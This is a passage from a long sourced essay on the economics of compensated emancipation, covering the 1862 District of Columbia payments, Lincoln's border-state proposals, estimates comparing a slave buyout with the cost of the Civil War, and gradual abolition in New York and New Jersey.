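Coakley attached the deeds. In March 1850 Walter W. W. Bowie, a Maryland planter, had sold Mary to Coakley and two other men for $150 in cash and $350 in promissory notes. The $500 total matches Mary's valuation in the estate of Bowie's grandmother, according to *Adding one more person known to have been enslaved by Magruder descendant* (2024), a genealogy article from Magruder's Landing. The two other buyers signed their shares over to Coakley in December 1861, four months before the Act. Coakley had bought Ann in 1857 for one dollar.

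Coakley had never formally freed Mary, so the law treated her children as his slaves too. Magruder's Landing explains that a free Black man might remain his wife's legal owner because kidnappers seized free Black people in Washington, and a husband could often recover his wife more quickly by proving that he owned her than by proving that she was free.

He had to describe his family as merchandise on the printed form. He wrote that Mary did all his cooking, washing and housework, that Ann earned $8 a month as a nurse and chambermaid in a doctor's household, and that he knew of no defect in the younger children that would reduce their value.

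Coakley's award is usually given as $1,489.20. That is exactly 43.8 percent of $3,400, which fits the commission's formula but implies that the commissioners valued his family at $100 more than he had asked. Mitchell reports that they rejected two Black men who had bought their own freedom and then sought compensation for their wives and children. If the award figure is right, Coakley was not one of them. He had saved for years to buy his wife out of slavery, and the award returned part of what slavery had cost the family.

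### The July supplement

More than 150 owners never filed. Some were openly disloyal, some lived in Maryland, and some did not know where the people they claimed had gone. The people these owners had held had no official record of their freedom, which could be dangerous in a city between two slave states. On 12 July the U.S. Congress passed a supplementary act that let these freed people file the papers themselves and receive a certificate if the commissioners found their statements true.

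Congress also freed anyone held under any state's laws who had worked in the District since 16 April with the owner's consent. A Maryland owner who hired a woman out to a Washington family lost his claim to her, and the supplement offered him no payment. The supplement's last section barred District courts from excluding witnesses because of color.

The commissioners received 166 of these petitions and denied 22. Most depended on whether the owner had agreed to the person living in the city. Philip Meredith had lived there for 25 years, and he received his certificate after a white clerk testified that Meredith's owner, the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, had known and approved. Elizabeth Johnson had two Black witnesses who confirmed that she had long lived in Washington, but neither could show that her owner had agreed to it, and the commissioners denied her petition.

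### Did owners take people out of the District first?

While Congress debated the bill, newspapers reported that owners were "running out" the people they held, usually to Maryland. The *National Republican*, a Washington newspaper that favored abolition, reported that owners were removing the most valuable people and leaving behind those for whom $300 seemed a fair price. One owner replied that this was not the reason for the departures, because there were no buyers and compensation was the only hope of getting anything. Others said Maryland owners were calling back people they had hired out. The *Republican* blamed mainly secessionists, who would not be paid in any case.

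The totals do not suggest that owners removed large numbers of enslaved people from the District before emancipation. The 1860 census counted 3,181 enslaved people there, and one of the bill's sponsors estimated 3,200 during the debate. Owners later claimed compensation for about 3,100 people, and other enslaved people petitioned for themselves. These figures are not directly comparable, because some of the 3,100 had already run away and some of the self-petitioners belonged to owners in Maryland or Virginia. The figures are consistent with a few dozen removals, but not with the removal of half the enslaved population, as some people predicted. A leading Baltimore dealer had bought no one for a year, which makes large-scale sales even less likely.

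Reidy, in *Winding Path to Freedom*, describes a farmer named McCormick whose land crossed the Maryland line and who schemed to keep the people he enslaved there, among them a woman of 25 with children aged five and four. In what appears to be the same case, Civil War Washington reports that the owner moved people to the Maryland side a few days before the District's emancipation act took effect, and that the commissioners freed them because they kept crossing back. When another man came to the commission's office to collect his papers, a constable seized him, and the general commanding the city had the constable arrested.

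Some people left on their own. Alice Addison fled to Maryland with her two daughters and three grandchildren on 13 April because she feared that the government would deport freed people to Africa. They came back in September and registered their freedom (Davis, *Slavery and Emancipation in the Nation's Capital*, 2010).

### Lincoln's offers to the border states

Lincoln had wanted to start with Delaware, which had only 1,798 enslaved people. In the fall of 1861 he drafted two bills for its legislature, one ending slavery by 1867 and the other by 1893, with the federal government paying the state $719,200 in bonds. *Compensated Emancipation*, from Mr. Lincoln and Freedom, recounts that Lincoln's allies in Delaware discussed the drafts widely but met so much opposition that they never introduced them.

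On 6 March 1862 Lincoln asked Congress to resolve that the United States would give financial aid to any state that adopted gradual abolition. Congress passed the resolution in April, but it appropriated no money, and Lincoln called it "merely initiatory." He hoped that if the border states began to free people, the Confederacy would stop expecting them to join it.

The *New York Times* objected to the expense of compensated emancipation. On 9 March, Lincoln asked its editor to compare the price with the cost of the war (*Abraham Lincoln to Henry J. Raymond*). Five days later, he sent the full calculation to James A. McDougal, a California senator, assuming a price of $400 a person and war spending of $2 million a day (*Letter to James A. McDougal*, Teaching American History).

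| Place | Enslaved people, 1860 | Cost at $400 each ($ million) | Days of war spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 1,798 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Maryland | 87,188 | 34.9 | 17.4 |
| District of Columbia | 3,181 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Kentucky | 225,490 | 90.2 | 45.1 |
| Missouri | 114,965 | 46.0 | 23.0 |
| Total | 432,622 | 173.0 | 86.5 |

The buyout would have paid for itself only if it shortened the war by at least 87 days. Lincoln thought it would, but the four border states were already on the Union side, so the effect depended on how much the Confederacy was still counting on them to join it.

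Lincoln met the border-state members again on 12 July, the day Congress's supplement for the District became law. In his *Appeal to Border State Representatives to Favor Compensated Emancipation* he told them that the war would be substantially over if they had all voted for the March resolution. He also warned that the "mere friction and abrasion" of the war would end slavery in their states, leaving them with nothing in return. They rejected the proposal by twenty to eight, according to an edition of Lincoln's writings.

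### Why the congressmen refused

Calvert, Menzies and eighteen colleagues from Kentucky, Virginia, Missouri and Maryland gave the majority's answer on 14 July in *Border State Congressmen to Abraham Lincoln*. They held that slavery was a matter for each state, and many of them doubted that Congress had the power to spend money on ending it. They also complained that Congress had rushed the March resolution through without giving them time to consult their constituents.

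Much of the border-state congressmen's reply to Lincoln concerned cost. Because the resolution was open to every state, they calculated that buying the freedom of all four million enslaved people in the country at the District's rate of $300 each would cost $1.2 billion, and sending them abroad another $400 million. For Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky, Missouri, Virginia and Tennessee alone, they put the total at about $478 million, including colonization. Lincoln's estimate was $173 million because he had left out Virginia, Tennessee and the cost of colonization.

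The border-state congressmen also doubted that the money would ever come. A Kentucky senator had moved to add $500,000 to the March resolution, but the Senate had voted it down by a wide margin. The congressmen said they could not ask their constituents to give up slavery for an unfunded promise. They wrote that their states would consider the offer if Congress first put enough money at the president's disposal, but they did not commit to accepting it.

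The minority's reply, printed in the Wellsburg Herald as *Minority Response of Border State Representatives to the President*, promised to ask voters to consider the plan. Its signers believed that Confederate leaders had offered to abolish slavery in return for foreign help. They argued that if the South could give up slavery to destroy the Union, the border states could at least discuss giving it up to save the Union.

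On 14 July, *Message from President Lincoln* recommended a bill under which the president would deliver bonds to any state that abolished slavery, at once or gradually. A House version set compensation at $300 for each enslaved person, in thirty-year bonds at 5 percent. Goldin (1973), in *The Economics of Emancipation*, calculates that this was slightly less than half of 1860 prices in the border states. The offer was thus about as generous as the District's, but unlike the District's owners, the border states could refuse it.

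On 22 July 1862, without waiting for the border states, Lincoln told his cabinet that he intended to free enslaved people in the areas in rebellion, as a military measure and without compensating rebels. The Emancipation Proclamation of 1 January 1863 did not apply to the border states, so he kept trying to buy emancipation there.

In his annual message of 1 December 1862, Lincoln proposed a constitutional amendment. Any state that abolished slavery before 1900 would receive federal bonds for each enslaved person counted there in the 1860 census. People whom the war had already freed would stay free, and loyal owners would receive compensation for them. Lincoln argued that Northerners should share the cost because they too had profited from cotton and sugar. He also thought delay would make the debt easier to bear by spreading it over more taxpayers. He projected a population of 103 million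 by 1900, but the census that year counted 76 million. Congress never sent the amendment to the states.

Missouri came closest to a deal. In January 1863 a House committee reported a bill to give the state bonds if it abolished slavery immediately. Both houses passed versions of the bill, but the session ended in March before they agreed on one.

### Abolition without payment

Slavery in the border states broke down much as Lincoln had predicted, with enslaved people fleeing to Union lines and men enlisting in the army. Maryland's voters approved a new constitution by a margin of 375 votes out of almost 60,000, and it freed everyone still enslaved there on 1 November 1864. A Missouri convention abolished slavery on 11 January 1865. Slavery remained legal in Kentucky and Delaware until the Thirteenth Amendment ended it throughout the country in December 1865. Slave owners in the four states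 received no compensation for abolition. At the House bill's rate of $300 a person, they would have shared about $129 million in bonds.

Some former owners still hoped to be paid. In 1867 Maryland had them register the people they had held when the state abolished slavery, in case the federal government ever offered compensation. Walter Bowie, who had sold Mary to Gabriel Coakley seventeen years earlier, was among those who registered.

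Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in July 1868, forbids the United States and every state to pay "any claim for the loss or emancipation of any slave." It makes no exception for owners who had stayed loyal to the Union. Republicans in Congress wrote the ban because they feared that Southern members, once readmitted, would join with Northern Democrats and vote to compensate former owners.

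## The cost of a nationwide US buyout compared with the Civil War

The border-state congressmen estimated that a nationwide buyout would cost $1.2 billion, less than half the 1860 market value of the country's enslaved people. Economic historians have since calculated what a buyout at full market prices would have cost taxpayers and compared it with the cost of the Civil War. The war cost the country far more, but the two sums were much closer for the North alone, which would have had to pay for most or all of a buyout.

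### The price of freeing everyone in 1860

Goldin (1973) estimates the cost of a hypothetical law that frees all enslaved people at once and pays owners in full. She assumes full payment because most members of the wartime Congress thought owners were entitled to it. Using Southern probate records and bills of sale, she values all enslaved people in 1860 at $2.7 billion, or nearly $700 each. The country produced about $4.2 billion of goods and services that year, so the federal government would have had to borrow. Because slavery rested on state law, the federal government would have given bonds to the states, which would have passed them on to owners.

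Goldin argues that the government could have bought the freedom of every enslaved person at 1860 prices. Buying most of a stock usually drives up its price, because the last sellers can charge more as supply shrinks. But she reasons that planters could still have hired the people they had freed, so labor would not have grown scarcer.

Her bonds run for thirty years at 6 percent, like those in some of the bills Congress considered during the war. To pay off a debt D in equal annual installments on those terms, the government must pay

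A = D × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻³⁰)

each year, which for $2.7 billion comes to about $196 million. Goldin gives $195.48 million. Divided among 26.9 million white residents, children included, that is $7.25 a head, or about 5 percent of an average income of $141. Freed people would have paid nothing. A 5 percent bond, which the House offered the border states, would have cost about $176 million a year, but Goldin chose the higher rate so as not to understate the price.

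White Southerners would have financed part of their own compensation through this tax. To compensate them fully, the government would have had to refund what they paid and charge everyone else more. Goldin puts the higher tax at $9.66 per person. That looks slightly too high, because she assumes the Confederate states held about 20 percent of the population, and dividing the same sum among the other 80 percent gives $9.06. Either figure is below 7 percent of income.

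The valuation is less certain than the tax arithmetic. In 1964 the economist Louis Rose estimated a total about $1 billion higher than Goldin's. He relied partly on prices that the historian U. B. Phillips had collected from New Orleans bills of sale. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman later drew a new sample from the same records and found prices about 20 percent lower for field hands aged 18 to 30, and Goldin used their prices. Nobody knew why Phillips's prices were higher. Cutting Rose's total by 20 percent removes only about $0.7 billion of the gap, so other differences must explain the rest.

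Many white people in both regions also insisted that freed people leave the country, which would have added to the cost. Goldin considers removing four million people quickly virtually impossible.

She also considers a gradual scheme, in which children born from 1860 on would go free at 25, so nobody would leave slavery until 1885. She projects how many people would still be enslaved in 1890 and what they would sell for, including $1,772 for a man in his prime. At 6 percent interest, the government could have covered that price by setting aside about $309 in 1860, compared with roughly $1,200 to free a similar man at once. Drawing on her paper, the economic historian Ransom concludes that keeping children enslaved until 18 or 21 would have reduced the cost substantially.

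### What the war cost each side

Goldin and Lewis (1975), in *The Economic Cost of the American Civil War*, added up what the two sides spent and lost. The amounts below are in millions of 1860 dollars, discounted at 6 percent to June 1861.

| Item | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 2,291 | 1,011 |
| Costs the draft shifted to soldiers | 11 | 20 |
| Destroyed property | none counted | 1,487 |
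| Soldiers killed | 955 | 684 |
| Soldiers wounded | 365 | 261 |
| Less extra pay for danger | −256 | −178 |
| Total | 3,366 | 3,286 |

The direct cost of the war was therefore about $6.65 billion, roughly two and a half times Goldin's price for a buyout.

They valued a dead soldier at the wages he would have earned. For each year after the war, they estimated how many of the 360,000 Union dead would still have been alive, multiplied that by the average wage, and discounted the result to 1861. This comes to about $2,650 a man, and they used the same amount for the 258,000 Confederate dead. They assumed that a wounded man lost half his earning power. They subtracted soldiers' pay in excess of civilian earnings, which presumably compensated for some of the danger, to avoid counting the same loss twice.

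The Southern figures are less reliable. Confederate and state records show spending of only $618 million, but the army seized goods without paying for them and often failed to pay its troops. Goldin and Lewis therefore assumed that a Confederate soldier's labor cost as much as a Union soldier's and his equipment half as much. They estimated property losses from census valuations taken as late as 1880, and thought the result was probably too high.

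Counting wages and ruined buildings leaves out disrupted trade and the South's slow recovery. To capture these, Goldin and Lewis estimated what Americans would have consumed without a war and compared it with what they did consume:

Indirect cost = the sum, for each year t from 1861 to 1909, of (consumption without war − actual consumption) ÷ 1.06^(t − 1861)

In 1865, for example, Southerners consumed an estimated $429 million of goods and services. If consumption per person had kept growing at its 1839–1859 rate, they would have consumed $902 million. The difference, discounted over four years, adds $374 million to the total. In this calculation, the North returned to its prewar consumption trend by 1879, but the South was still about 35 percent below its own in 1909.

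The total was $14.7 billion, including the lost consumption of the dead, and the South bore nearly two-thirds of it. This figure replaces the direct cost, so the two should not be added together. It also depends heavily on assumptions about how the economy would have done without the war. If consumption per person had grown by only 1 percent a year until 1879, and wartime consumption had fallen more gently, the total would be about $10.1 billion.

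The imagined economy without the war also still had slavery, so the method counts the output lost when freed people chose to work fewer hours as a cost of the war. Goldin and Lewis put this effect at up to $1.96 billion. In a 1978 revision they removed it, along with the effect of slower growth in demand for cotton, and Ransom gives the resulting total as $10.4 billion.

### Two answers to whether a buyout was cheaper

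According to Voteview's *The Economic Costs of the Civil War*, the money the war consumed could have bought the freedom of all enslaved people at market prices and given each freed family forty acres and a mule, with $3.5 billion left over. The case for a buyout is even stronger than that suggests, because compensation moves money from taxpayers to owners within the country, whereas war uses up goods and kills people.

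But the South bore half the direct cost of the war and would have received the buyout money. If the North had paid for the whole buyout, including refunds, it would have spent $2.7 billion to avoid $3.4 billion in direct war costs. At Rose's valuation, the buyout would have cost the North more than the war did. In 1974, the economist Gerald Gunderson likewise put the costs of the war and of compensated emancipation at roughly the same order of magnitude, between $2.5 billion and $3.7 billion. Ransom takes this to mean that going to war made as much economic sense as buying out the owners.

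Lincoln's figure of $2 million a day for the war gives a similar result. At that rate, a $2.7 billion buyout would have cost as much as 1,350 days of fighting, and the war lasted about 1,460.

Ransom doubts that the North would ever have agreed to a buyout. Even with payments spread over 25 years, he writes, it would have tripled federal spending, and even people who wanted to end slavery were unwilling to pay that much. People also disagreed about which groups should bear the cost. The war showed that the government could find enough lenders. By Ransom's figures, the federal debt rose from $65 million in 1861 to $2.7 billion in 1865, the same number as Goldin's buyout price, though the dollar had lost much of its value by then. But Northerners were lending to a government fighting to hold the country together, and there is little sign that they would have lent as much to enrich planters.

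### Why the two sides did not settle

Owners had profited from holding on to the people they enslaved. Ransom's *The Economics of the Civil War* (Essential Civil War Curriculum) puts the value of all enslaved people at about $300 million in 1805 and close to $3 billion in 1860, when it made up 12 to 15 percent of all real wealth in the United States. During the 1850s, prices rose about 5 percent a year faster than inflation. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, calculate that the yearly profit from an average enslaved person justified a price of about $430, while actual prices averaged around $750. They attribute the gap to rising cotton prices and to owners' expectation that they could move people west to more profitable land. The 1860 price therefore already included the growth that buyers expected, but an owner who was more optimistic than the market would still have refused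 to sell at that price. A buyout would also have replaced an asset that Goldin thinks returned about 10 percent a year with a bond paying 6 percent, although she notes that the bond was much safer.

Payments to owners would also not have compensated other white Southerners who depended on the slave economy. Ransom, using Gunderson's estimates, reports that enslaved people's labor supplied about a quarter of white income in the eleven Confederate states and 31 percent in the seven main cotton states. He thinks that even white Southerners who enslaved no one saw a threat to slavery as a threat to their whole economy.

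A writer for Econlib doubts that any sum would have been enough and quotes Adam Smith's remark that "the pride of man makes him love to domineer." After the war, white Southerners kept up segregation and political violence for a century despite the economic cost, which is hard to explain if they mainly wanted money. Goldin's partial reply is that if owning people brought prestige, buyers paid for it, so the market price already included it. This accounts for an individual planter's prestige but not for the rank that slavery gave every white person over every Black person, because nobody could buy or sell that rank separately.

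Goldin suggests that both sides rejected compensated emancipation because they underestimated the cost of the war, although she allows that the North may have fought rationally, expecting to gain from winning. With perfect foresight, the South would have known that it was going to lose the enslaved people anyway, along with $3.3 billion in direct costs, so almost any payment would have left it better off. But it would also have known how much the war was going to cost the North, and Goldin notes that it could then have held out for far more than the market price.

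The bargain would also have required both sides to keep their word for decades. Owners would have depended on Congress to tax Northern voters for thirty years, and Northerners would have depended on Southern states not to bring forced labor back under another name. The second risk was real, since Southern states restricted Black workers' movement and held down their wages after emancipation, as Hornbeck and Logan point out. Gunderson and later writers apply similar reasoning to secession, arguing that the North could no longer have enforced any limit on slavery's expansion once the South had left the Union.

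### What slavery cost the people enslaved

All these comparisons leave out the people whom the buyout would have freed. Hornbeck and Logan count them. They define the economic gain from freeing one person as

Gain = c − r

where c is the yearly cost that slavery imposed on the person and r is the yearly cost to the owner of using that person's labor. They put r at $60. About half of it was food, clothing and other upkeep, and the rest was the yearly return on the person's market price.

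In the main example, c, the yearly cost of enslaved labor to the worker, is $420. An enslaved person produced $60 worth of output a year, and the same person in freedom would have produced about $40, because nobody could force them to work as hard. Emancipation therefore reduced output by $20 per person. But it also reduced the cost of the work to the worker from $420 to $40, the wage for which people did it voluntarily. The gain is $380 minus $20, or $360 a year per person. For four million people that comes to $1.44 billion, which is 35 percent of US GDP in 1860.

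The result depends almost entirely on c, which nobody can observe. Hornbeck and Logan estimate it in several ways. After the war, planters offered freed people about two and a half times the usual pay to return to gangs, the closely driven work groups used on cotton plantations, and most refused. Applying that multiple to a $40 income gives a minimum of $100. Adding pay for the hours outside work, which owners also controlled, gives $180.

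Their higher estimates use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay people require to take dangerous jobs. If a worker wants a raise of 150 percent of salary to accept an extra 1 percent chance of dying each year, the implied value of a life is 150 times the salary. For someone earning $40 a year, that is $6,000, or $420 a year at 7 percent interest.

| Basis for the cost of enslavement | Yearly cost per person | Yearly gain from emancipation | Share of US GDP |
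|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for gang labor | $100 | $0.16 billion | 3.8% |
| Gang labor plus hours outside work | $180 | $0.48 billion | 12% |
| Value of life, 100 times income | $280 | $0.88 billion | 21% |
| Value of life, 150 times income | $420 | $1.44 billion | 35% |
| Value of life, 200 times income | $560 | $2.00 billion | 48% |

Hornbeck and Logan's main estimates put the gain from emancipation at 4 to 35 percent of GDP, which they equate to 7 to 60 years of technological progress at the pace of the time. Using the average American income of $130 instead of $40 would raise the gain to 125 percent of GDP.

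The lowest figure leaves out whippings, the sale of family members and nearly everything else that distinguished slavery from hard work, so it is almost certainly too low. The higher figures apply a method designed for small risks of death to a lifetime of bondage, and Hornbeck and Logan accept that it may overstate or understate the true cost. The same method would also raise the estimated cost of the war, because valuing the 618,000 dead at $6,000 each gives $3.7 billion, more than double Goldin and Lewis's figure for those deaths.

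The gain is in well-being, not GDP, which falls after emancipation in this model. In the model of Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), by contrast, aggregate GDP rises by 9.1 percent because formerly enslaved workers leave farming and move North, where manufacturing and services expand.

The gain to the freed person alone is more useful for judging a buyout than the total gain. DeLong (2023) explains in *What Does Hornbeck & Logan's $1.44 Billion "Aggregate Economic Gain" from Emancipation* that the total equals what freed people gained minus the income former owners lost. In the main example, the freed person gains $390 a year and the owner loses $30. Capitalized at 7 percent, those amounts are worth about $5,570 and $430. Even with c at its minimum of $100, freedom is worth $1,000 to the person, well above Goldin's average price of nearly $700.

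The market price of enslaved people measures only what owners could extract from them, so it is a poor measure of what ending slavery was worth. Hornbeck and Logan calculate that the average price would have had to reach $5,600 before slavery became economically efficient. Enslaved people would have outbid their owners if they could have borrowed against their future wages.

Counting the gain to the enslaved strengthens the case for a buyout over leaving slavery in place, even at a price well above the market's. It does not favor war over a buyout, since either would have brought the same gain. It also makes a gradual scheme look much more expensive. If each year of delay cost the enslaved $1.44 billion, the loss would have passed Goldin's $2.7 billion estimate for a buyout in less than two years. At the lowest estimate of the yearly loss, that would have taken about seventeen years, and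 her gradual scheme would have freed nobody for twenty-five.

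## Gradual abolition in the northern United States, 1780 to 1827

Goldin's gradual scheme for the South had a precedent in the North. Between 1780 and 1804 Pennsylvania, Connecticut, Rhode Island, New York and New Jersey passed gradual abolition laws. These laws did not free people who were already enslaved. They declared children born later free but made them work for the mother's owner into their twenties. Latin American governments later copied this arrangement. Owners received most of their compensation in the children's labor, so the states needed little cash, although New York and New Jersey still paid some.

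Slaveholders were a small minority of northern voters. *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition* puts the enslaved share of the population at 2 percent in the North and 43 percent in the South.

### Who stayed enslaved, and for how long

Pennsylvania's assembly passed the first of these laws in March 1780, by 34 votes to 21. Children born to enslaved women after the law passed would serve the mother's owner until they turned 28. They would then receive the same "freedom dues" as an indentured servant, such as the tools of their trade, according to the Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery*. People already enslaved remained so for life if their owners registered them by 1 November 1780. An owner who missed the deadline lost the right to hold them and received no payment. The act also limited labor contracts with Black adults to seven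 years, because the assembly expected people to evade the law by bringing in workers bound for much longer (Encyclopedia Virginia, *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery (March 1, 1780)*).

The assembly did not settle whether the children of these servants would also owe 28 years of service. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in *Miller v. Dwilling* (1826) that they would not. Goldin quotes the court's objection that requiring this service could keep families in servitude "to the end of the world."

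New York's legislators debated abolition in 1785, 1796, 1797 and 1798 before passing a law in 1799. Opposition was strongest in the counties where Dutch-descended farmers held many slaves. The act, reprinted in The Free Womb Project's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery*, required boys born after 4 July 1799 to serve until 28 and girls until 25. It left everyone born earlier enslaved for life. In 1817 the legislature decided to free those older people on 4 July 1827. The youngest of them turned 28 that summer, the same age at which owners had to release men born after the first law.

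| Law | People already enslaved | Children born afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 1780 | Slaves for life, if registered | Served until 28 |
| New York, 1799 | Slaves for life | Men served until 28, women until 25 |
| New York, 1817 | Free on 4 July 1827 | Served until 21 |
| New Jersey, 1804 | Slaves for life | Men served until 25, women until 21 |

Under the New York State Legislature's *An Act Relative to Slaves and Servants (1817)*, a woman born a slave in 1795 was free in 1827, but her son, legally born free in 1816, could be held until 1844. The last children born under the law finished their service in 1848. Owners could also sell a child's remaining years of service. *The Gradual Emancipation Program, 1799 to 1848* (2007), a thesis chapter on New York, found 24 such sales, including that of Jane White, a nine-year-old whose next sixteen years of service were sold for $57 in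 1809.

A few people remained enslaved in New York after 1827, because the law did not cover everyone born outside the state and let travelers keep slaves there for up to nine months. The 1830 census reported 76. Douma (2020), in *Complications in the New York slave count after 1827 (census of 1830)*, estimates that the real number was between 38 and 51, because enumerators had entered some free Black women in the wrong column.

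New Jersey took the longest to abolish slavery. Mount Vernon's *Gradual Abolition Act of 1780* describes New Jersey's law as a concession to slaveholders. According to Milestone Documents' *Pennsylvania*, the state turned its remaining slaves into indentured servants, and a few hundred were still indentured in 1850.

### What freedom at 28 cost an owner

In their 1974 article *Philanthropy at Bargain Prices*, Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that these laws cost northern voters little because the enslaved people paid for most of abolition with their own labor. They applied the same method to Britain's apprenticeship. Goldin had made a similar calculation in 1973.

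A newborn's market price can be split at the age of freedom, A. One part is the value of the child's work up to that age, minus upkeep. The other is the price the grown person would fetch at that age, discounted back to birth:

Price at birth = net value of service until age A + (price at age A) ÷ (1 + r)^A

A gradual abolition law that frees children at 28 takes from the owner only the value of their labor after that age. If an enslaved man of 28 sells for $400 and the interest rate is 10 percent, the owner's loss at the child's birth is $400 ÷ 14.4, or about $28, because money growing at 10 percent a year multiplies about 14.4 times in 28 years.

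Goldin also discounted at 10 percent, the return she thinks slave owners earned. She took Maryland prices for people aged 25 and 28, discounted them to birth, and subtracted the result from the price of a newborn to find what the years of service were worth. The interest rate makes a large difference over 28 years. At 6 percent, the loss in the example would be $78 instead of $28. Some children died before 28, which reduces the expected loss. If six in ten survived, the $28 would fall to about $17.

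Most of an owner's wealth was in people whom the law did not free. A hypothetical New York household in 1799 has an enslaved man worth $400 and an enslaved woman worth $350, who has three children, one, three and five years later. Immediate abolition without payment would cost the owner $750. Under the 1799 act he loses about $28 at each birth, and the three losses have a combined present value of $63, about a twelfth of $750. The enslaved people bear the other $687 through their labor, most of it from the man and the woman, who work for him for life, and the rest from the children, who work for him until their mid-twenties.

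Hornbeck and Logan's estimates of the cost of bondage would make their share larger still.

### Why 28 for men and 25 for women

Goldin reports Engerman's explanation for the ages at which the New York and New Jersey laws freed children. Owners had to pay to raise a child for years before the child could do useful work. If the law freed children too young, owners would never recover that cost and would abandon them at birth. If it freed them late, owners would keep every child but hold each one longer than was needed to pay for the upbringing. The earliest age that avoided mass abandonment was the one at which the value of a child's service to the owner, minus the cost of upbringing, was roughly zero when calculated at birth.

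Suppose a child costs $24 a year for the first eight years, which is what New York paid from 1802 to board one, and then brings in a little over $32 a year after upkeep. At 10 percent interest, the owner breaks even if the service ends at 28. If it ends at 21, he loses about $21, measured in value at the child's birth. Even an owner who only breaks even at that interest rate takes a great deal from the worker, since he spends $192 over the first eight years and collects about $645 over the next twenty.

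The theory also accounts for the lower ages for girls. Fogel and Engerman found that girls began to earn more than their keep at about seven and a half, a year before boys, and earned more than boys until 19. An owner therefore recovered the cost of raising a girl sooner. But towns already bound out poor girls until 18 and poor boys until 21, so legislators may have just followed custom. Pennsylvania's age of 28 for both sexes fits the theory less well, because it gave owners several profitable years of a woman's work.

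Sale prices suggest that many owners lost money raising children. In 1814 a Westchester man paid $25 for a seven-year-old boy named France, who had 21 years left to serve. Six years of boarding at the state's rate would have cost $144. An owner who fed a child from his own farm spent less, but probably still more than $25.

### New York's payments for abandoned children

New York's legislators added a clause in 1799 to win over slaveholders. Within a year of a child's birth, the owner could file a notice giving up the right to the child's service, but still had to support the child until its first birthday. The child then became a legal pauper in the care of the overseers of the poor, the local officials who ran poor relief. The state paid up to $3.50 a month for the child's board until the overseers could bind the child out to a master.

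The act did not prevent the overseers from boarding the child with the owner who had just given it up. The thesis calls this a disguised form of compensated abolition, and the accounts of New Utrecht, in Kings County, support this. Fourteen people there received money for boarding abandoned children between 1800 and 1805, and ten of them were the former owners. William Denyse abandoned a boy named Adam in July 1801, kept him for the next three years, and collected $80.96. Most towns' records do not name the people who boarded the children, so the proportion of former owners may have been different elsewhere.

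The payments could easily exceed the loss the law imposed. In the break-even example, three years of board at $3.50 a month, paid from the child's first birthday to the fourth, are worth about $95 at birth. An owner who then took the child back as an indentured servant gave up only the last seven years of service, because the overseers had to free male paupers at 21 and female paupers at 18. For a boy, those years are worth about $21 at birth. But owners could not be sure of getting the child back. Of fifteen abandoned children whom the thesis traces to later indentures in Southfield, on Staten Island, seven went to the original owner and eight to someone else.

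In ten towns with full records, owners abandoned 143 of the 384 children registered between 1799 and 1804, or 37 percent. Engerman's theory predicts minimal abandonment, but it does not account for a state that pays owners to abandon children. In March 1802 the legislature cut the payments to $2 a month and ended them at age four for healthy children. The abandonment rate in the ten towns fell from 46 percent in 1801 to 32 percent in 1802 and 28 percent in 1803.

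Money was not the only motive. Most of the owners who abandoned children gave up just one, often the only eligible child they had, and the thesis suggests that small households did not want extra children to raise.

The state's comptroller, Elisha Jenkins, expected to spend $2,500 in 1802, but the bills came to $10,553. By 1804 they had reached $20,866, or 6 percent of the state budget, and the legislature ended new abandonments in March of that year. It kept paying for children already on the rolls until 1824, by which time it had spent $92,055. The thesis estimates from the spending that owners abandoned at least 1,243 children statewide.

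New Jersey adopted the same clause in February 1804, as New York was giving it up. By December 1805 petitioners there were complaining that slaveholders commonly abandoned children and then collected $36 a year for supporting them. The legislature repealed the clause in 1806 but still owed money for children already abandoned. Those payments took 30 percent of the state budget, excluding spending on prisons and the militia, in the fiscal year ending November 1808, and more than 40 percent the next year. New Jersey stopped them in 1811.

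For the children, abandonment meant earlier freedom but a greater risk of losing their mothers. John Baxter of Flatlands abandoned a girl named Dianna in 1801 and received money for boarding her. In 1804 he sold her mother and two siblings to another owner, but he could not send Dianna with them because he no longer had any right to her. A few families did better. The overseers in Eastchester returned one child to its mother, and those in Flushing bound two children to Black men who were probably relatives.

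The New York Slavery Records Index's *Birth registrations and abandonments* notes that, especially after 1804, a child recorded as "abandoned" may have stayed in the household while the owner gave up only the right to the child's future service.

### Sales to the South

An owner could avoid the loss by selling the person in a state where slavery had no end date. According to Econlib, prices for enslaved people generally peaked when they were in their mid-to-late twenties, so northern owners had to free men and women at about the age when southern buyers would pay the most for them.

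New York banned the purchase of slaves for removal from the state in 1788, and anyone sold that way was entitled to freedom. Some owners still tried to sell people out of state. *Transition to Freedom* (2007), another chapter of the thesis, describes how Henry Mortisen of Kings County sold a man named Cato, with his wife and four children, to a Georgia buyer, who hid them in New York City and tried to put them on a schooner. The New York Manumission Society, an antislavery group that took such cases to court, got the family freed in 1802. In 1825 the owner of Sojourner Truth, later a famous abolitionist, sold her five-year-old son Peter to a neighbor, and a member of the neighbor's family took him to Alabama. Truth won a court order that brought Peter back and freed him.

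New York owners had more incentive to sell slaves to the South after 1817. Suppose a man of 25 would have worked another 25 years and was worth $400 as a slave for life. Discounted at 10 percent a year, the ten years of work left to a New York owner were worth only about $271, while a southern buyer could still hold him for life.

The census counted 20,343 slaves in New York in 1800 and 10,088 in 1820. Goldin calculated that there would have been about 29,300 in 1820 if their number had grown by 20 percent a decade, so 19,205 people were missing from the count. She concluded that owners had freed them, abandoned them as children or smuggled them south. The historian Edgar McManus believed that smuggling explained much of the decline, and estimated the profit on an able-bodied person at £40 after commissions, insurance and shipping. Newsday also reports that historians agree illegal sales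 were common, though it calls the documentation sketchy.

But the 20 percent growth rate counts children born after 1799 as slaves, though legally none of them were. Without new births, the number of slaves would have fallen even if no owner had freed or sold anyone. If 2 percent had died each year, the 20,343 slaves would have dwindled to about 13,600 by 1820, leaving some 3,500 people unaccounted for instead of 19,205.

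The true gap is wider than 3,500 because, as Douma points out, enumerators often counted bound children as slaves. In New York's six southern counties alone, the 1820 census listed 1,080 Black children under 14 as slaves. Excluding them raises the unexplained number to about 4,600, though a higher death rate would lower it.

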